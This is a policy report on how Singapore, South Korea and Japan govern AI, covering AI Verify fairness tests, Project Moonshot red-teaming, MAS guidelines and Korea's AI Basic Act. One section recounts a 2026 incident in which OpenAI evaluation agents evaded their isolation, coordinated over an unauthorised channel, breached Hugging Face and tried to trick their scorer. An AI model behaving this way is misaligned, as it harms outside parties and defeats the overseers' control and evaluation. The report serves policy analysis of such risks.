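| Of those who repaid, how many the model rejects | 80 | 162 |
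| Of those who defaulted, how many the model rejects | 170 | 88 |
| Share of all borrowers the model approves | 75% | 75% |
| Share of reliable borrowers the model rejects | 10% | 18% |

The model approves 75% of each group, so by that measure it treats them equally. But it wrongly rejects 18% of the women who repaid (162 of 900) and 10% of the men who repaid (80 of 800), a gap of eight percentage points in the second measure, the false negative rate. The two measures give different results because women in this sample repaid more often than men, but the model approves both groups at the same rate.

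AI Verify puts results like these into a report with charts and a summary of the process checks. The bank can show the report to its board, customers or regulator. The toolkit does not determine whether an eight-point gap is acceptable. A bank that wanted to look good could also report only its approval rates. An informed reader could ask for the other measure, but a typical customer would not know to.

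IMDA consulted companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and DBS Bank while developing AI Verify. Their input probably made the tests easier to use, but it also meant that companies likely to be tested helped design the tests. This is one reason to want outside scrutiny of what the tests omit.

### Project Moonshot and the Starter Kit

The original technical tests did not suit chatbots well, because a chatbot can answer the same question in many ways. IMDA released Project Moonshot for such systems on 31 May 2024. It combines benchmarking, red-teaming and baseline testing in one open-source tool (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot*, 2024). A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a method for scoring the answers. Red-teamers try to provoke bad behaviour, adjusting their approach as they learn what works.

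The Starter Kit is IMDA's voluntary guide to choosing and running these tests. It concerns applications built on language models, such as a bank's customer service chatbot, more than the underlying models. An earlier version, which AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* describes, covered four risks:

- hallucination, in which an application states false information as fact
- undesirable content
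- disclosure of private data
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to get around an application's safeguards

The final version from IMDA has five and includes bias in decision-making.

In AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, a tester selects an application or model in Moonshot, enters the key that lets the tool send it questions, and picks a test such as data disclosure. Suppose the imaginary bank sends its chatbot 300 prompts that try to extract other customers' details, and the chatbot leaks something in six of its replies, a leak rate of 2%. The bank fixes the fault, repeats the test with new prompts and finds no leaks.

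A score of zero does not prove that the chatbot never leaks. If an event never happens in *n* independent trials, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*, which here is 3/300, or 1%. This assumes that the test prompts resemble those the chatbot will receive in use, and determined attackers will look for prompts the testers missed. For a chatbot that handles thousands of conversations a day, a leak rate just under 1% might be far too high.

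Some companies already bring in outside testers. Singapore Airlines, for example, worked with IMDA and the testing company Resaro to test an AI search assistant. According to Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, they aimed to give later testers of similar products a method to follow. IMDA also runs the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which pairs companies with specialist testers.

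### Where binding rules already apply

Singapore's financial institutions face more pressure than most companies to manage AI carefully. In 2024, MAS, the financial regulator, reviewed how major banks used AI, and it drew on that review when it proposed guidelines the next year (MAS, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management*, 2025). It issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that the guidelines apply to every financial institution and every form of AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the provisions on oversight and risk-management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect a year later.

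By the first date, the imaginary bank should have assessed the risks and have an inventory that includes its credit model and chatbot, with the approved uses and the people accountable for each. By the second, it should be able to test and monitor both systems and keep them under human control. MAS expects stricter controls where AI has a large effect on customers. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* gives credit decisions and insurance underwriting as examples. A basic policy, such as a ban on entering client information, is enough for proofreading emails.

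The bank is also accountable for AI it buys. If it cannot reduce the risks of an outside service to an acceptable level, MAS advises it to consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. So a bank can stop using a frontier model it distrusts, although it has no power to make the developer change the model.

MAS's guidelines are soft law, so a bank that departs from them commits no offence and pays no automatic fine. But MAS licenses and inspects financial institutions, and it considers how well they follow its guidelines when judging their overall risk. A bank therefore has a much stronger reason to follow MAS's guidelines than a retailer has to follow IMDA's frameworks.

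The Cybersecurity Act of 2018 legally requires owners of designated critical computer systems, such as those that support power and water supplies, to report incidents, arrange regular audits and assess their risks. These duties apply whether or not an attacker uses AI. The advice specific to AI agents is less settled. The Cyber Security Agency released an addendum on them in October 2025, according to Computer Weekly, but IMDA's June 2026 text still cited it as a draft.

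Narrow statutes cover some online harms. The Online Criminal Harms Act of 2023 lets authorities order platforms to block content connected with certain crimes. During the election period, a 2024 amendment to election law bans realistic AI-made or manipulated material that shows candidates saying or doing things they did not say or do. Both laws are in force. Parliament acted in these cases because it could identify a specific harm and someone able to stop it, which fits the official preference for legislating only where needed.

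Singapore's binding rules on the most serious dangers from AI mostly concern defending against them. An audit, for example, may help a power company survive an AI-aided cyberattack. In July 2026 MAS and the banking association also formed a taskforce on the cyber and technology risks that frontier models pose to banks. None of these measures requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

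### What the tests leave out, and the official reply

Companies choose whether to test their products with AI Verify and Moonshot, and IMDA sets few pass marks. A company can publish a poor score and still sell the product, unless a law or a regulator such as MAS stops it.

The tests focus on deployed applications. Moonshot can connect directly to a model, so testers could in principle use it to look for dangerous knowledge of biology or hacking, but the Starter Kit's listed risks do not include such knowledge. A banking chatbot could therefore pass every Starter Kit test even if its underlying model could help someone plan a cyberattack.

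This focus on applications was deliberate. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) observed that most testing effort had gone into the safety of models. It called for a shift towards the reliability of complete applications, because the same model may be safe enough for drafting emails but far too unreliable for a hospital. However, application testing depended on someone else having examined the model properly, which no Singaporean rule ensured.

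Officials reply that this is a first stage. Writing for the World Economic Forum (2023), they called voluntary self-assessment "a start". Participants in the AI Verify Foundation's testing pilot asked for common standards on what to test and how, and for a system to accredit testers. The foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) presents the Starter Kit as an initial response to some of these requests. Teo promised in the September 2026 post to build stronger technical capabilities to evaluate frontier models, and Singapore's AI safety institute is responsible for part of this work. In October 2026, the government also took up the question of stronger safeguards.

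The reply is convincing for ordinary products. IMDA's testing has moved from credit models to chatbots and then to agents in four years, and a future law could make those tests mandatory. The reply is less convincing for frontier models, because the gap there is partly legal. Better tests would help officials know what to look for in a new model, but officials would still need the developer's permission to examine it before release.

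## South Korea: a framework law with light enforcement

South Korea legislated first, whereas Singapore's officials want to develop tests before they legislate. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, with 260 of 264 members voting in favour, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It puts far more specific duties on companies than Japan's AI Promotion Act does. But the fines are small, and the science ministry (MSIT) has put off most enforcement for at least a year.

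### The government's case

Legislators proposed the first AI bill in July 2020. By late 2024 the Assembly had 19 AI bills, which it merged into one. Choi (2025), in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, notes that the merged bill passed with overwhelming support from both main parties, despite the turmoil that followed President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law.

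When the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) announced the vote, it argued that the country needed a basic law to make its AI industry more competitive and to give people AI they could trust. Yoo Sang-im, then the minister, expected the law to reduce uncertainty for companies and encourage large investments, and hoped this would help make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. He called the law's passage "not the end but the beginning", according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*.

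Officials have since acknowledged that the law is unfinished. Two days before the Act took effect, Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister at MSIT, told reporters that it had passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going," not because it was perfect, The Korea Herald reported. This is a reasonable argument for a law whose details officials can change by decree and guideline. But it makes planning harder for companies, which have to prepare for their duties while officials are still working out what those duties involve.

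### What the Act contains

Most of the Act does not regulate companies. The list of articles from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) has 46 entries, and only six, Articles 31 to 36, set out what companies must do or try to do about transparency and safety. Another 17 are in a chapter on developing AI technology and the AI industry, which covers subjects such as research, training data, start-ups, skilled staff and data centres.

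The law's promotional side is still growing. In October 2026 the Cabinet approved an amendment on training data that contractors produce in government projects. From April 2027 contractors will have to share this data through a public platform, with exceptions for trade secrets and personal data, according to Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026).

The Act also gives a legal basis to the bodies that run AI policy, including the AI safety institute, which had already opened in November 2024. The president chairs the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which coordinates policy across ministries, and MSIT draws up a national plan every three years. Lee notes that the government had not yet set up the AI Policy Center, another body in the Act.

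The current national plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), runs to 2028 and covers twelve fields, from computing infrastructure and Korean-made models to defence and culture. None of the fields has safety in its title, although one deals with regulatory reform. The Act does not apply to defence and national security. The Council wants separate legislation for those areas, according to 세계일보's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동*.

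Companies have duties under the Act if they offer AI in any of three groups, which can overlap:

- High-impact AI is AI used in listed fields where it can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights.
- Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video.
- High-performance AI covers models that meet the compute threshold and other criteria of the safety duty in Article 32.

### A loan service under the high-impact rules

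The Act applies to businesses that develop AI and to those that build it into their own services, as the law firm Cooley explains. For example, it covers both a software company that sells a credit model and a lender that uses the model in its phone app to approve or reject loan applications without anyone at the lender reviewing them.

Before launch, the lender has to work out whether its service is high-impact. According to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), AI is high-impact if it is used in a listed area and has the potential to significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists ten areas, and the government can add others by decree. One area covers judgements with a significant impact on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments.

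The lender therefore meets the first condition. The second depends on how serious the harm could be. Being refused credit for a new phone is an inconvenience, but a family that can't get a loan for a rental deposit can lose its home.

MSIT has added a test that is not in this definition. According to Digital Today, the ministry considers a system controllable if a person intervenes in the final decision, and excludes it from the high-impact category. Nobody intervenes in the imaginary lender's decisions, so its service is probably high-impact. If the lender paid an officer to confirm each decision, it could argue that the service was no longer high-impact, even if automation bias led the officer to accept everything the model proposed.

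Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, raised a related problem at a seminar in November 2026. If employees consult an AI score before they decide, Kang said, someone has to establish how much the score influenced the result, and the criteria for this need to be clearer. The journalist 김 reported the remarks in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026).

Mok writes that a lender that cannot decide may ask MSIT, which has 30 days to answer and can take up to 30 more. The lender does not need the ministry's approval to launch, according to The Korea Herald's *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI*.

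If the service is high-impact, the lender has the duties below, which Cooley and the International Trade Administration list. The examples show one plausible way to meet them.

| Duty | What the lender might do |
|---|---|
| Advance notice | Tell people before they apply that AI will assess them |
| Risk management | Identify how the model could fail, for example through outdated income records, and make someone responsible for each risk |
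| Explanation | Give a rejected applicant the main criteria, such as existing debt and missed payments, and a summary of the training data |
| User protection | Take complaints, correct wrong data and reassess the application |
| Human oversight | Authorise a credit officer to overturn decisions and switch the model off |
| Documentation | Keep records of all these measures |

The lender must also try to assess how the service affects fundamental rights, and must publish how it has met its duties, for instance on its website.

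The explanation could be the hardest part, because the lender needs information from the software company to summarise the training data. The Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) reports that the Act only obliges developers to make an effort to supply it. The lender could therefore owe applicants an explanation it cannot give.

None of the duties in the table sets a maximum error rate. If the model wrongly rejected creditworthy women far more often than creditworthy men, the lender might still comply with the Act by recording the problem, explaining its decisions and putting an officer in charge. It could, however, be breaking other laws.

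### Notice and labels for generative AI

Suppose the lender adds a chatbot that answers questions about loan decisions. The chatbot is generative AI, so the lender has to tell users about it in advance and label its output. Inside the app, a notice before the conversation or a logo on the screen is enough.

The rules are stricter for anything that leaves the app, such as a letter that the chatbot writes and an applicant downloads. According to Digital Today, the lender can either put a visible label on the letter or both tell the applicant in text or audio that AI wrote it and embed machine-readable data in the file. Realistic fakes, such as a video of a presenter who does not exist, need a label that the audience will clearly recognise, given factors such as their age.

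These duties apply to companies that provide AI, not to people who merely use it. *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026) counts broadcasters and publishers as users. So if the lender made an advertisement with another company's video generator, the duty to label it would probably fall on that company.

Labelling has confused companies more than anything else in the Act. 조 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that MSIT's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, 212 of them about transparency. One complaint is that invisible marks are hardly worth using, because a company that chooses them still has to tell people in words.

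The Federation of Korean Industries (FKI), which represents large companies, has a broader worry about the Act's definition of generative AI, which is AI that imitates the structure and characteristics of its input data to produce results. The FKI fears that this could include software that calculates a score or a probability, in which case the lender might have to label its credit scores as AI-generated. That reading seems strained, since the definition's examples are text, images, sound and video, but a cautious lender might label the scores anyway.

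### Orders, fines and the grace period

Sources differ slightly on when MSIT can fine a company. The Korea Herald reports that the ministry first orders a company to correct a breach and fines it only if it ignores the order. Cooley says the ministry can also fine companies for failing to tell users about AI, and foreign companies for failing to appoint a required local representative. On either account, a lender without a risk plan would not be fined unless it disobeyed an order or refused an inspection. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000, and the Act does not impose criminal penalties for breaking these duties.

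A fine of that size would have little effect on a bank. But according to Cooley, MSIT can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, and a lender that had to close its app for a month could easily lose many times the maximum fine.

For now, MSIT is mostly not using these powers. Cooley describes a one-year grace period for fines, while another law firm, Shin & Kim, says it also covers investigations and corrective orders. Shin & Kim's account fits Digital Today's report of MSIT's announcement on 21 January 2026. According to that report, the ministry deferred both fines and investigations for at least a year and said it would investigate only in extremely exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. MLex, which published the official statement, also summarises it as covering both fines and investigations.

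The confusion may come from how the policy developed. In October 2025 Bae Kyung-hoon, Yoo's successor as minister, was still considering whether to include investigations, according to The Asia Business Daily. He told parliament that start-ups felt significant pressure from the prospect of being investigated.

The grace period lasts until at least 22 January 2027. Officials said at the start that they might extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions. In late October 2026 the Busan Ilbo still reported a grace period of at least one year and mentioned no extension.

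During this period the Act works much like soft law. Companies classify their own products, rely on guidelines to interpret their duties, and run almost no risk of a penalty. Parts of the Act would remain soft even under full enforcement. For example, a company that makes a weak attempt at an impact assessment can still say that it made an effort.

The law only partly resembles soft law, because its duties already bind companies and MSIT can start enforcing them without going back to parliament. Japan's Cabinet Office had no such option in the Grok case. MSIT can also investigate during the grace period, but only in the worst cases, such as deaths and violations of rights, so an investigation would usually come too late to prevent the harm.

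### The high-impact category since January 2026

At the January briefing, officials said no service in South Korea yet counted as high-impact AI, though they thought fully autonomous vehicles might qualify in the future. The category may have been empty because high-impact AI, as the Korea Herald describes it, means fully automated systems in critical sectors. A bank's loan system would fall outside that description if staff sign off on the loans, even though the Act names loan assessments.

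The help desk received 117 enquiries about high-impact AI up to September, but that month the Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026) reported that MSIT had received only ten or so formal requests to confirm whether a system was high-impact. Companies have good reasons to prefer the help desk, which keeps consultations confidential and accepts anonymous questions. A formal request can take two months and brings the service to the ministry's attention. With fines suspended, a company also risks little by deciding for itself that its service is not high-impact. It is unclear whether MSIT has classified any service as high-impact since January.

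Amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 did little to settle which AI systems are high-impact. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) describes two of the changes, under which public bodies give priority consideration to AI products and services, and vulnerable groups get help with AI. Neither affects the high-impact classification.

MSIT is working on the definitions separately. It published a draft notice on the duties for high-impact AI in March and one on the safety of high-performance AI in July, but had finalised neither by late October. It is also revising its guidelines on which systems are high-impact and what their operators must do, partly by collecting cases in which AI has caused harm. It hopes to finish in January 2027 and has promised the new guidelines by the middle of that year. Unless MSIT extends the grace period, which could also end in January, companies may become liable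 to fines before they have the final guidance.

### The complaint that the Act is vague and burdensome

ITIF, a Washington think tank that usually argues for lighter technology regulation, praises the Act's provisions on data, talent and industry in its Korean summary as a possible model for other countries, but objects to the rest. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) criticises broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers", and ITIF argues in the Korean summary that labels, compute thresholds and high-impact designations are likely to create paperwork without making companies more accountable.

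This is a fair criticism of the risk plan, which the imaginary lender could write and then ignore. It is less convincing about notice and explanation, because an applicant who learns that software rejected her over a debt she has already repaid can dispute that specific error.

ITIF's proposed remedy could also make the Act vaguer. ITIF wants the rules to apply only to AI systems that "create novel governance challenges". A lender can easily tell whether its software assesses loans, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether a credit model, a kind of tool banks have used for decades, poses a novel challenge.

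Korean start-ups have complained about vagueness too. Lim Jung-wook, co-head of the industry group Startup Alliance, asked why South Korea had to be the first. According to The News International's *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation*, MSIT replied that it would keep looking for ways to minimise the burden. The legal publisher Chambers reported that MSIT also planned a task force, starting in February 2026, to review the Act and its guidelines.

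At least one foreign company approves of the gradual start. Frederico Costa, who leads AI policy in the region for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said in an October 2026 speech that it was right to spend the first year on guidance before enforcement (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). AWS has an obvious interest in late enforcement. Costa's argument also depends on the guidance arriving during that year, and by late October MSIT had still not finalised two important notices.

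In the same month, the FKI sent MSIT 19 requests on behalf of its members. It asked the ministry to finalise the notices quickly and to divide duties between developers and the companies that use their models. For instance, a company that turned a general office tool into a loan-screening service would manage the new risks. The FKI also said that publication on websites exposes core technology, and asked the government to replace it with a duty on developers to pass safety information to the companies that deploy their models. This change would help the lender in the example explain its decisions, but it would leave journalists and applicants with less information to examine.

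Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, would go further to make the rules predictable by putting the criteria for a "significant" impact in the Act or a binding decree rather than a ministry notice. Companies would then know better how the law would apply to them, but MSIT would lose some of the flexibility that its case for the law depends on.

### The complaint that the Act protects too few people

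Other critics think the Act leaves gaps for the people AI affects. Kang's main example was a bank that builds its own model to screen loan applications. The Act applies to businesses that "provide" AI, so such a bank could argue that it provides loans and only uses AI internally, and might conclude that it need not tell applicants about the AI. Kang did not claim that such banks are exempt, but asked the government to rule out that reading. Kang pointed out that applicants who do not know that software assessed them would find it hard to challenge the result or seek redress.

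A bank that bought its model could similarly argue that it is a user of the vendor's software, since users have no duties under the Act. That argument would be weaker for the imaginary lender, whose app offers customers an AI-based service directly. Two lenders could treat applicants identically but have different duties because of how they obtained or delivered the technology.

At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, criticised the Act for including too little on compensation. This is a more serious problem with AI agents, because investigators may struggle to identify which of an agent's steps went wrong. Jeong wanted companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident, and wanted clearer links between the Act and existing rules on damages and insurance. But Jeong warned against adding rules merely because someone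 expects a problem, and said the government should first assess what a new rule would cost and achieve.

Another gap, Cho notes, is that the Act has no provisions specifically protecting minors who use AI services. Legislators have begun to respond to such complaints with amendment bills, one of which would classify AI that assigns and manages work as high-impact, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

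The gap Kang identified should be one of the easier ones to close. The FKI wants lighter rules for AI that companies use internally, except for high-impact systems. The government could therefore exempt an ordinary AI office assistant and still make clear that a bank screening loans with its own model has the same duties as any other lender.

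## The case that deployment rules cannot reach catastrophic risk

South Korea's disputes over loan software and chatbots concern products that people already use. Sceptics argue that rules for such products, however well written, can do little about catastrophic risk. Researchers developed much of this argument from American and European law, but it applies at least as strongly to countries that rely on softer rules. The argument consists of five claims, which can be judged separately.

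| Claim | Conceptual or empirical | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments cannot learn by revising their rules if the first failure is irreversible | Mostly conceptual | Evidence that small, recoverable failures reliably precede a catastrophe, and that officials act on them |
| Harm can arise in training or internal use, before any deployment | Empirical | Outside tests showing that developers can reliably contain their most capable models |
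| Voluntary duties bind careful companies and miss careless ones | Empirical | Data showing that companies with weak safety practices adopt guidelines and improve because of them |
| The developers are abroad, out of reach | Empirical | A frontier developer based in one of the three countries, or a foreign one that changes a model because one of these governments asked |
| Local testers see applications and not the model's dangerous capabilities | Empirical | A local test that finds a dangerous capability before a model's release |

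### Trial and error needs survivable errors

Agile governance depends on trying something, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. Japan's second AI Basic Plan, in the Cabinet Office's translation, asks every organisation to cultivate a spirit of "trying first" without being bound by infallibility. That is sensible advice for the imaginary retailer whose hiring software rejected too many women. The retailer found the fault within three months and could have invited those women to apply again, but nobody could reverse an engineered pandemic in that way.

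*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares advanced AI with other dangerous technologies. It judges biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides the closest matches, because their harm can also spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. Rules in those fields commonly require risk evaluations, restrict access to the material and make companies disclose safety-critical information. The UK's AI Security Institute has described its worst case as "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems", as quoted by a member of the House of Lords in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief.

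Trial and error stops working after an error that nobody can undo. If, for illustration, the chance of an irreversible disaster were 1% a year, the chance of at least one over twenty years would be about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). Revising the rules every year would lower that figure only if officials learned something useful in the years without a disaster.

Whether deployment rules can reach catastrophic risk is an empirical question. Aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses, and AI has near misses too. OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The incident is some evidence against the sceptics, since it was recoverable and OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards. But it does not show that a warning would precede every catastrophe.

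### Harm before deployment

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined four sets of frontier AI rules that American and European lawmakers had passed or proposed. They found that all four could miss some internal deployment, meaning the use of a model only inside the company that built it. They blame assumptions inherited from product regulation: that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from outside use, and that duties start when a product reaches the market.

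A model can be more dangerous inside the company that built it than outside. Employees may use a version that complies with any request, and the company may let it change code or start training other models. Outsiders are also less likely to notice a problem, because an internal model has no customers to complain about it and no reviewers to test it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

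Stix and colleagues are especially worried about a model that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while helping them build its successors. That scenario is still speculative. The July 2026 incident was less extreme, but it was real and happened before release.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test case

OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, using weaker safeguards than in its public products. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI attributes most of this activity to a research model it had not intended to release.

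OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they identified 1,200 agents communicating through an unauthorised channel, 700 of which took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

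OpenAI staff had seen some of the signs in late May, when an internal team observed agents communicating in this way and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

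OpenAI reports that the agents obtained limited private data, along with credentials for some of Hugging Face's systems. This was not a catastrophe, but it shows that a model can harm outsiders before it becomes a product. If the agents had instead broken into a company in Tokyo, Singapore or Seoul, which rules would have applied to OpenAI?

Under Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, OpenAI would have been expected to manage the risks but would have faced no penalty for failing to. Under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, the government could probably have studied the case and sent the company guidance, but neither the guidelines nor these powers would have stopped the evaluation.

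Singapore's framework for AI agents gives relevant advice on limiting access, but it is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that deploy agents. The Cybersecurity Act would have required the victim to report the attack if it owned a designated critical system. When a member of parliament asked in August about the OpenAI attacks, the digital ministry (MDDI, 2026) referred her to a reply that Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, had given on 5 May, two months before the break-in.

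In September, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal in June. In October, another member, Alex Yam, asked whether frontier developers had to notify the authorities promptly about cyber incidents. Tan answered that Singapore "cannot just wait for other people to tell us that they are hacking us", according to The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S'pore government agencies*. He put the onus on local organisations to protect themselves.

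South Korea comes closest to having an applicable rule. The safety duty in its AI Basic Act depends partly on training compute, so it could cover a model that has no users. But the Act applies to businesses that "provide" AI, and the lawyer Kang Ji-won asked about banks' internal models because of that wording. OpenAI could argue that it had not provided the research model to anyone. It is also doubtful whether any current model meets all the criteria for the duty. MSIT's power to suspend a dangerous service would have been of little use against a test.

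All three countries have ordinary hacking laws, but such laws generally punish people who knowingly gain access without permission, and OpenAI's staff did not know what their agents were doing to Hugging Face.

The incident exposes a gap in soft law that hard law only partly fills. According to Kwon and Casper, the EU's duty to report serious incidents covers a model's whole life cycle, and California gives developers 15 days to report. Japan and Singapore place no comparable duty on developers. Officials might have learned of the incident sooner under such a duty, but OpenAI could not have reported a break-in that it had not noticed.

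### Careful companies and careless ones

Companies that follow a voluntary guideline may well be those that would have taken care anyway. This weakens any voluntary scheme, but it matters much more for catastrophic risk. If nineteen of twenty similar-sized developers follow official advice on fraud, the scheme could prevent most of the harm. The same compliance with advice on biological weapons would protect far less, because an attacker needs only the twentieth developer's model.

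Teo, Singapore's digital minister, has accepted part of this argument. CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* reports that on 2 October 2026 she called AI companies' safeguards "important, but insufficient" because malicious users can switch to openly available models, which anyone can download and run. Binding rules have the same problem, since no Singaporean statute could remove a model from computers all over the world.

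The line between careful and careless companies is also less clear than the claim suggests. On 9 November 2026, ten companies signed a declaration promising to work on common evaluations for dangers including loss of control. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Japan's Sakana AI among the first signatories, but not Google, Meta or xAI. OpenAI also signed, four months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A company willing to make safety commitments can still miss warnings, and a company missing from the list may simply object to the text.

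### Foreign developers and local testers

Schwab and colleagues estimate that no company based in the three countries had reached the frontier by July 2026. That alone does not show that deployment rules cannot reach catastrophic risk, because a government that cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco can still set conditions for selling AI in its own market. Those conditions would not help with a model like OpenAI's research prototype, which the company was not trying to sell.

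Local testing has similar limits. Singapore's Starter Kit is meant for testing applications. Even a tester who examined the public version of a model directly might underestimate what the model can do, because that version may refuse requests that an internal version would carry out.

Teo acknowledged in October that AI sometimes develops faster than governments and outside evaluators can fully examine it, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. That could change. A safety institute with skilled staff and early access to a model might find problems that application tests miss.

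### Official statements on extreme risk

Singapore's ministers now discuss extreme risk openly. Teo told parliament in a written answer on 6 October 2026 that the government does not dismiss "catastrophic or even extinction-level" risks, but does not assume they will materialise. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* reports that her approach is to monitor the evidence, build technical capabilities and work with other countries.

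Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, had been more specific at the United Nations in September. He warned that people could lose control of autonomous systems, that rogue actors could use AI to make weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones, and that AI could cause economic, social and political upheaval. He thought it was too late to halt development because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, he instead proposed exploring a UN framework convention.

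A year earlier, officials had treated the subject more as a consumer protection issue. When a member of parliament asked in October 2025 about AI agents that behave in unforeseen ways, MDDI (2025) pointed to laws on personal data, fair employment and broadcasting. Ministers now describe the danger very differently, but Singapore has not yet placed a new legal duty on frontier developers.

Japan's Cabinet describes the dangers more narrowly. In the governance chapter of its second plan, it gives large-scale failures from chains of malfunctions as an example of technical risk and autonomous cyberattacks as an example of national security risk. It also tells the police and other agencies to prepare for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It does not list loss of human control among its examples, although it wants developers to build control functions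 into their models.

South Korea's main texts are even less explicit. The AI Basic Act's definition of high-impact AI does not mention weapons or loss of control, and the national action plan has no field named for safety. Yet South Korea hosted the 2024 summit where AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and 세계일보 reports that the government has set up a task force on superintelligence.

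Of the three governments, only Singapore was among the first signatories of the September call for control of frontier AI, and none was among the first to sign the November declaration. This is weak evidence of where they stand. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) notes that Britain and France were also missing from the first signatories in September, and both statements remained open to new signatures.

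### The reply

Defenders can accept that extreme risks are real and still object to legislating early. Teo (February 2026) warned in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* that badly targeted requirements could give citizens "a false promise" of protection. For example, a law ordering developers to prevent loss of control would sound reassuring, but nobody yet has a reliable test for compliance. On this view, the government can start with a framework law or a safety institute and strengthen it when better evidence arrives.

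Singapore has started to do this. Tan told parliament the government was reviewing how to strengthen its existing rules for AI agents, according to The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. Teo listed possible measures, including more rigorous testing, independent evidence that safeguards work and tighter controls on deployment.

However, these measures are for essential services and other high-risk uses. In July, MDDI (2026) told parliament that the need for regulation depends on how a technology "is deployed", the harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. Officials who start by looking at how a technology is deployed could easily overlook a research model that nobody has deployed. Tightening the rules in this way would improve the deployment rules but leave the gap that Kwon and Casper identified.

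The argument for defence is stronger, because it does not depend on who launches an attack. A bank that fixes a weakness in its systems is safer from an escaped agent, a criminal with a downloaded model and a hostile state. The Straits Times' *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* quotes Teo as saying there is "no better alternative" to stronger cyber defences. The July incident partly supports her view, since Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

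Defence works less well against other catastrophes. Disease surveillance and vaccines could limit an engineered pandemic, but probably not before many people died. If a highly capable model escaped control and copied itself widely, stronger passwords at banks would solve only a small part of the problem.

Defenders also argue that small states gain more from cooperation than from duties they cannot enforce. In the September call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders asked companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and give qualified evaluators enough access, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. Singapore could learn far more from such a system than from an order that an American company ignored. Teo gives a similar reason for not requiring access to models in Singapore, as she fears that a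 rigid rule would make companies less cooperative.

But even with cooperation, voluntary duties let a company withhold what it prefers not to share. Balakrishnan himself called a lack of trust among countries a fundamental obstacle to common safeguards.

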